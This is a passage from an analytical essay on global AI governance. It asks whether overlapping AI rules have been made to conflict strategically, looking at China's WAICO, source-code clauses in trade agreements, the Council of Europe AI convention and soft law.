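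### What monitoring would detect

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring the AI regime complex under three headings. "Conflict" would measure how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict or undermine one another. "Coordination" would cover liaison, joint projects and rules that reinforce one another. "Catalyst" would cover whether institutions were moving to fill gaps, such as the lack of clear international law on AI-enabled cyberwarfare. They suggested surveying experts and officials, mapping which institutions cite which, and using software to test whether one text implies or contradicts another. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could then review the results regularly.

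This would have been a useful way to find problems like the one with HFCs. But software that compares texts would flag the HFC clash and the imaginary UN treaty in the same way, although liaison might solve the HFC clash and would do little about the treaty. Surveying officials about what the negotiators had intended could work better, though some would have reason to conceal a strategy.

Comparing texts can also give a wrong count of conflicts. In *After fragmentation*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zürn (2020) count a conflict only when those involved take incompatible positions on which norm or rule should prevail. By that standard, a contradiction between texts is not yet a conflict if everyone ignores it, and two vague texts that look compatible can still produce a serious one. Monitors would therefore have to follow how governments use the rules after adopting them, which would also help them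 notice when an accidental clash had become a strategic one.

### Working with many institutions

By 2024 several writers on AI governance had stopped looking for a single institution. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) argued that a regime complex suited AI for three reasons. Different bodies could work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Membership could vary, with some questions open to all states and others left to small coalitions or groups that include companies. Progress would not have to wait for treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify.

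They recognised that such a system could also produce gaps, duplication, forum shopping and rival institutions, especially between the United States and China. To address incoherence, they proposed negotiating shared principles at the outset. This might prevent many accidental conflicts, but a state that wanted a conflict could still refuse the principles or accept them in wording vague enough to permit almost anything.

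Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, gave an example of such wording. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU restricts facial recognition under that principle while China permits technology that identifies people's ethnicity. Roberts and colleagues called the existing arrangements a "weak regime complex", in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They preferred strengthening it to creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. They argued that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make it possible to control nuclear material, and that governments do not agree on AI's dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons. They also drew on Cihon and colleagues' warning that central mandates can be brittle.

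Their model was climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments relied less on one central agreement and encouraged action by cities, companies and smaller groups of states. They recommended common targets, shared information, partnerships between institutions and mechanisms for resolving conflicts, with the OECD as a temporary source of expert guidance. Most of these measures depend on participants wanting their rules to fit together. A conflict-resolution mechanism could deal with a deliberate clash only if states accepted its rulings, which would give the system some of the central authority that Roberts and colleagues considered unrealistic. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* is more favourable to the present arrangements and calls efforts to consolidate them premature.

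Regime complexes in other fields suggest that overlap is easier to manage when there is a hierarchy, in which institutions accept that one of them has the final word, or a division of labour, in which each does a different job. International financial regulation has both. More than 20 bodies set standards for separate subjects, such as accounting and banking risk, under the Financial Stability Board, and states have had little room to play them off against one another. Peacekeeping has a hierarchy, with the UN at the top, although many regional organisations do similar work. Climate governance has no top institution, but its bodies mostly specialise. Without either feature, states can more easily substitute one institution for another, and contradictory rules are more likely to appear and to last.

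AI seems to be close to that last situation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a body China has proposed, describes a 2025 mapping of more than a hundred AI institutions. The mapping found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The specialisation that Klein and Patrick hoped for had therefore not developed far. This allows states to use strategic inconsistency, but they also have easier options. A dissatisfied coalition that can choose between several similar bodies may simply move to another one, without writing a rule that contradicts the first body's rules.

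The weakness of most AI rules is a further obstacle to the tactic. Floridi (2026), in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that AI declarations lose force as they multiply, much as money loses value when a central bank issues too much of it. Floridi, who also co-authored the 2024 paper with Roberts, is more worried here about the number of institutions. His main distinction is between soft law that leads towards binding rules and soft law that replaces them. To tell them apart, he checks whether a declaration has a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for identifiable actors, and monitoring. He finds that the declarations of the AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026 mostly replace binding rules. The OECD's AI principles are a partial exception, because countries review one another's progress on them and the EU drew on them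 for its AI Act.

Floridi infers the loss of force from research on repeated warnings that lead to nothing and from the digital industry's long experience with voluntary codes, rather than measuring it directly. He accepts that he would be wrong if successive declarations turned out to have made binding agreements more likely.

Floridi also distinguishes between two causes of the excess. Institutions may issue declarations simply to show that they are relevant, or powerful actors may encourage fragmentation because weak rules suit them. He writes that the texts look identical in either case, so anyone monitoring the system would find it as hard to tell why weak declarations were issued as to tell why rules contradict each other. But the strategy he describes is different from strategic inconsistency. Powerful actors who want to avoid regulation can be content with many vague texts that never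 contradict one another. A coalition that wants to force a renegotiation needs a contradiction that its opponents care about, and they have little reason to care if neither text affects what they do.

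## AI rules since 2023: has anyone made them conflict on purpose?

Political scientists expected AI rules to conflict before most of the rules existed. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) described AI governance as a regime complex and thought legal inconsistencies were "likely to emerge" in it, because the leading AI powers want different things and actors choose the forum that suits them. In another passage, they attributed such inconsistencies to states negotiating overlapping rules in parallel, which creates conflict by accident. They proposed the subject for future research and did not predict how much of the conflict would be deliberate.

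There were already many places where someone could make AI rules conflict on purpose. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe count of 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than the 154 from national authorities. Geith, one of the co-authors, then mapped the institutions involved in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, using a new dataset covering 2015 to 2024 to describe the field's scale, diversity, density (how closely the institutions overlap) and hierarchy. A 2025 version, written with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, found no hierarchy among more than a hundred institutions. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) again describes the arrangements as young and partly overlapping.

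Overlapping institutions can have compatible rules, so mapping them does not show whether anyone has used strategic inconsistency. Three tests can show this. First, the two sets of rules must address the same conduct by the same actors, since otherwise everyone can obey both. Second, there must be evidence that the drafters of the newer rule wanted the clash, which is hard to find even in the dispute over plant genetic resources. Third, the clash must have reopened the older rule. A case that fails only the third test is still strategic inconsistency, but an unsuccessful attempt.

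### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists all 37. Sixteen are in Asia (which includes Russia in this list), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

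Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the business news outlet Yicai (2026) said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He also described the organisation as still in preparation.

The agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that the Council needs two-thirds of its members present for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended, 18 votes could be enough. WAICO could therefore adopt a controversial text over the objections of several members,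 as the FAO's majority did with its Undertaking on plants in 1983.

The Chinese government presents WAICO as help for poorer countries. President Xi Jinping said at the launch that it answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A China Central Television report republished by Haikou Net (2026) lists three priorities: building members' AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. According to the report, members remain free to work with others, and joining will not unnecessarily constrain their AI development. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

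The US government objects to international AI governance more generally. Its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's proposal, said that efforts in the UN, the OECD and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it called for countering Chinese influence in these bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes federal policy as an effort to extend state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to win a race with China. US opposition may weaken the UN's work on AI, but it isn't strategic inconsistency, which would involve using another forum to write a contrary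 rule.

#### Scoring the new body

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, completed in June 2026 by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, compares the planned body with fourteen other AI instruments and institutions. The researchers read each one's founding statement and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. They then combined five of these scores:

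orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. The researchers also scored openness of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, and formal structure, with one point each for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership.

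| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

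The researchers conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to be open to any state, apply no test of political values and focus on development. They predicted that its members would mostly be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, that it would impose no political condition on entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mainly by rich democracies. SESEC's membership list matches the first and third predictions. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia on that list also belong to the Global Partnership. SESEC also reports that any state may join WAICO.

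The index has limits, and the researchers acknowledge some of them. They have not tested whether other people would assign the same scores, and they coded WAICO from a proposal but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts. The signed agreement has since given WAICO a charter and voting rules, so its score of 1 for formal machinery is out of date. The formula also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. UNESCO's score therefore need not mean that it favours development over rights.

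More importantly for strategic inconsistency, the index measures what texts emphasise, not whether their rules conflict. The EU AI Act and WAICO are four points apart, yet a government could build data centres with WAICO's help and regulate them under rules copied from the EU. Two texts with identical scores could contradict each other if one required companies to publish their safety tests and the other required them to keep the tests secret.

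#### A rival body without a contrary rule

The researchers describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", a term from a 2014 article by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. It means that dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules or practices of an existing one. A comparable case is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and other supporters founded in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewable power. The two agencies competed for attention and influence, but a government could belong to both and follow the advice of either without breaking a rule of the other.

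WAICO is in a similar position so far. According to the Chinese television report, its agreement sets out purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and conditions of membership. These rules are for running an organisation and do not tell governments how to treat AI companies, so they cannot contradict the EU AI Act's requirements for those companies.

The members are also mostly different. No EU country has joined WAICO, and EU courts would enforce the AI Act in the EU whatever WAICO's Council decided. In the plant dispute, many states belonged to several of the clashing regimes, so a new text could unsettle their commitments elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI is Georgia, which signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and joined WAICO in 2026. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, will eventually have to adopt EU law. If WAICO wrote rules on how governments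 should regulate AI, Georgia and Serbia would be among the first to notice a clash.

There is no clash of rules to explain, so the evidence about intent concerns why WAICO was created, and it is mixed. SESEC reads WAICO as part of a long Chinese effort to build an alternative system of governance rather than accept existing rules. That would be a reason to write conflicting rules later. But the Tsinghua researchers considered whether WAICO was a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN or a coordinator for the Global South, and found that the last fit best. They call it "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". Its members could agree on a common position in Shanghai and then argue for it at the UN, which would not require WAICO's rules to conflict with the UN's.

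WAICO has not reopened an older rule either. It could do so if its work moves from training and technology transfer to standards. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

### Source code in trade agreements

Binding rules on source code, a much narrower subject, come closer to a real conflict. Source code is the text programmers write to create a program, and companies usually guard it as a trade secret. Regulators may want to read it to learn why an AI system behaves as it does.

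The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, restricts such access. Under its Article 14.17, a member may not demand the source code of software owned by a company from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. The ban applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Governments may still require companies to modify code to comply with laws consistent with the agreement. The article has no exception for regulators who want to inspect the code, so they would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions for purposes such as protecting health or privacy.

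Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020, protects source code and the algorithms expressed in it, and is not limited to mass-market software. But it allows regulators and courts to demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

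The EU AI Act gives regulators a right of access to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 74, the authorities that check products on the market can obtain a system's source code on a reasoned request if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted tests and checks based on the company's documents, or found them insufficient.

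These rules conflict less than they seem to. If an official has tested a suspicious hiring program, studied its documents and still cannot explain its results, reading its code would be very like the "specific" inspection that the USMCA permits. A clash is more likely if a government wants to read the code of every high-risk system before it goes on sale. A company could argue that such routine access is a condition of sale rather than a specific inspection, and the government could reply that it examines each product individually.

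The CPTPP and the USMCA bind governments, and the EU belongs to neither, so an American company that has to show its code to a German regulator cannot accuse Germany of breaking the USMCA. Canada and Mexico belong to both agreements, and either might face a conflict if it adopted a stricter version of the European rule. The EU's 2019 trade agreement with Japan also restricts demands for source code. This could conflict with the AI Act, although the agreement's general exceptions may cover it. In its 2023 agreement with New Zealand, the EU preserved the power of regulators and product-certification bodies to examine source code, apparently to keep its trade law and its AI law compatible.

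#### What the clauses were for

Supporters of the source-code clauses say they protect companies from being forced to hand over technology. American software companies had long complained that foreign governments, above all China's, demanded sensitive information in return for market access. The clauses directly address that complaint by banning governments from requiring source code as a condition of sale.

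Critics suspect a second purpose. Rethink Trade, an American campaign group, argued in 2023 that technology companies were using trade agreements for "international preemption", to stop legislatures from passing strict laws on privacy, competition and AI. The USMCA's extension to algorithms gives this argument some support, because regulators worried about discrimination often want to know how an algorithm reaches its decisions. But the exception for investigations counts against it, because negotiators who wanted to keep regulators out altogether would hardly have allowed inspections and enforcement. Companies may have had both motives, since they can fear foreign competitors and domestic regulators at the same time.

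Even if the critics are right, the dates rule out strategic inconsistency against the AI Act. The CPTPP's clause comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which negotiators finished in 2015, six years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. At most, negotiators wrote the trade clauses to prevent future rules. The Act's drafters are also unlikely to have wanted to reopen the trade clauses, because they made access to source code a last resort, and officials looking for a confrontation would have had no reason to do that.

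The United States changed its position on source-code clauses for a time because of a domestic argument about technology companies, not because of another treaty. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such a clause in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying it wanted to leave room to regulate large technology companies. The text that the negotiators published in 2024 has no source-code clause, but the USMCA clause stayed as it was.

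### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* is the AI treaty that overlaps most with EU law, and it contains a clause designed to prevent conflict between the two. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU but including all its members. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the AI Act. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the first day.

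Both instruments address the risks AI poses to people's rights, and EU countries are bound by one and can join the other. Two sets of officials working at the same time could easily have produced inconsistent duties, as happened with the biodiversity convention and TRIPS.

Under Article 27 of the convention, parties that are EU members apply EU rules to one another on matters the convention covers, as long as this does not undermine the convention's object and purpose or its full application with other parties. For an AI system used in both France and Germany, the AI Act would govern relations between the two countries, while the convention would apply in full between France and the United Kingdom. International lawyers call this a disconnection clause, and it works similarly to a savings clause. It sets out which rules EU members apply first, though conflicts are still possible because people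 may disagree about what the convention's object and purpose require.

The convention is also loosely worded. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination and leaves much of the implementation to each party. It covers public authorities and private actors working for them, but lets each party choose how to deal with the risks from other private companies. It exempts national security activities. These choices made it easier for the United States to sign and left fewer duties that could contradict the AI Act.

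The convention and the AI Act overlap in subject and membership, but the convention's text is strong evidence that its drafters wanted the two to be compatible. The convention has not led the EU to reopen the Act. The EU planned to meet its obligations under the convention mainly through the Act. It was also well placed to notice problems, because the Commission, which had proposed the Act, negotiated the convention for the EU.

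### When neither rule is binding

Most AI rules are not legally binding. Tallberg and colleagues found that global AI governance leaned towards soft law, and cited the legal scholar Thomas Burri's prediction that "supersoft" law would dominate, with much of it coming from standard-setting bodies outside the usual treaty forums. CERRE argues that countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore prefer soft law and harmonisation among many countries because they cannot match the United States or China and because much of the private power over AI is held abroad.

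Contradictory soft law puts little pressure on anyone. A state that signs one declaration supporting open access to AI models and another supporting restrictions on dangerous ones breaks no law, and it can say that each applies in different circumstances. No company loses a legal right while the two texts coexist, so the legal uncertainty does almost no harm. This is consistent with Floridi's argument that declarations lose force as they multiply, but it would be true even if there were only two.

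People who work with these instruments seem to find many of the differences tolerable. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among participants in an AI cooperation forum. The participants thought that jurisdictions differed mostly in language and infrastructure rather than underlying goals. One argued that technical systems need to work together, but that laws need only be compatible, so countries can keep different policies. Some said that the work of reconciling overlapping requirements fell hardest on small organisations and public bodies. But those organisations have little power to reopen a rule, and the summary contains no example of a government creating a contradiction to gain leverage.

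Tallberg and colleagues point out that soft law can still acquire considerable strength in practice later. Technical standards are the most likely to do so, because a manufacturer may be unable to build one product that meets two incompatible standards. They can also acquire legal weight through trade law. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

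This suggests how a coalition might use strategic inconsistency in AI. It could get WAICO to adopt a technical standard that contradicted the standards behind the EU AI Act, then argue in the WTO that the EU should have followed the international standard, at least for AI built into physical products. The EU would then have to defend its rule in a forum whose decisions it takes seriously. It could reply that WAICO's standard was not a relevant international standard, or that it gave too little protection to health or safety. The coalition would first need a finished standard, and WAICO is still setting up its Council and Secretariat.
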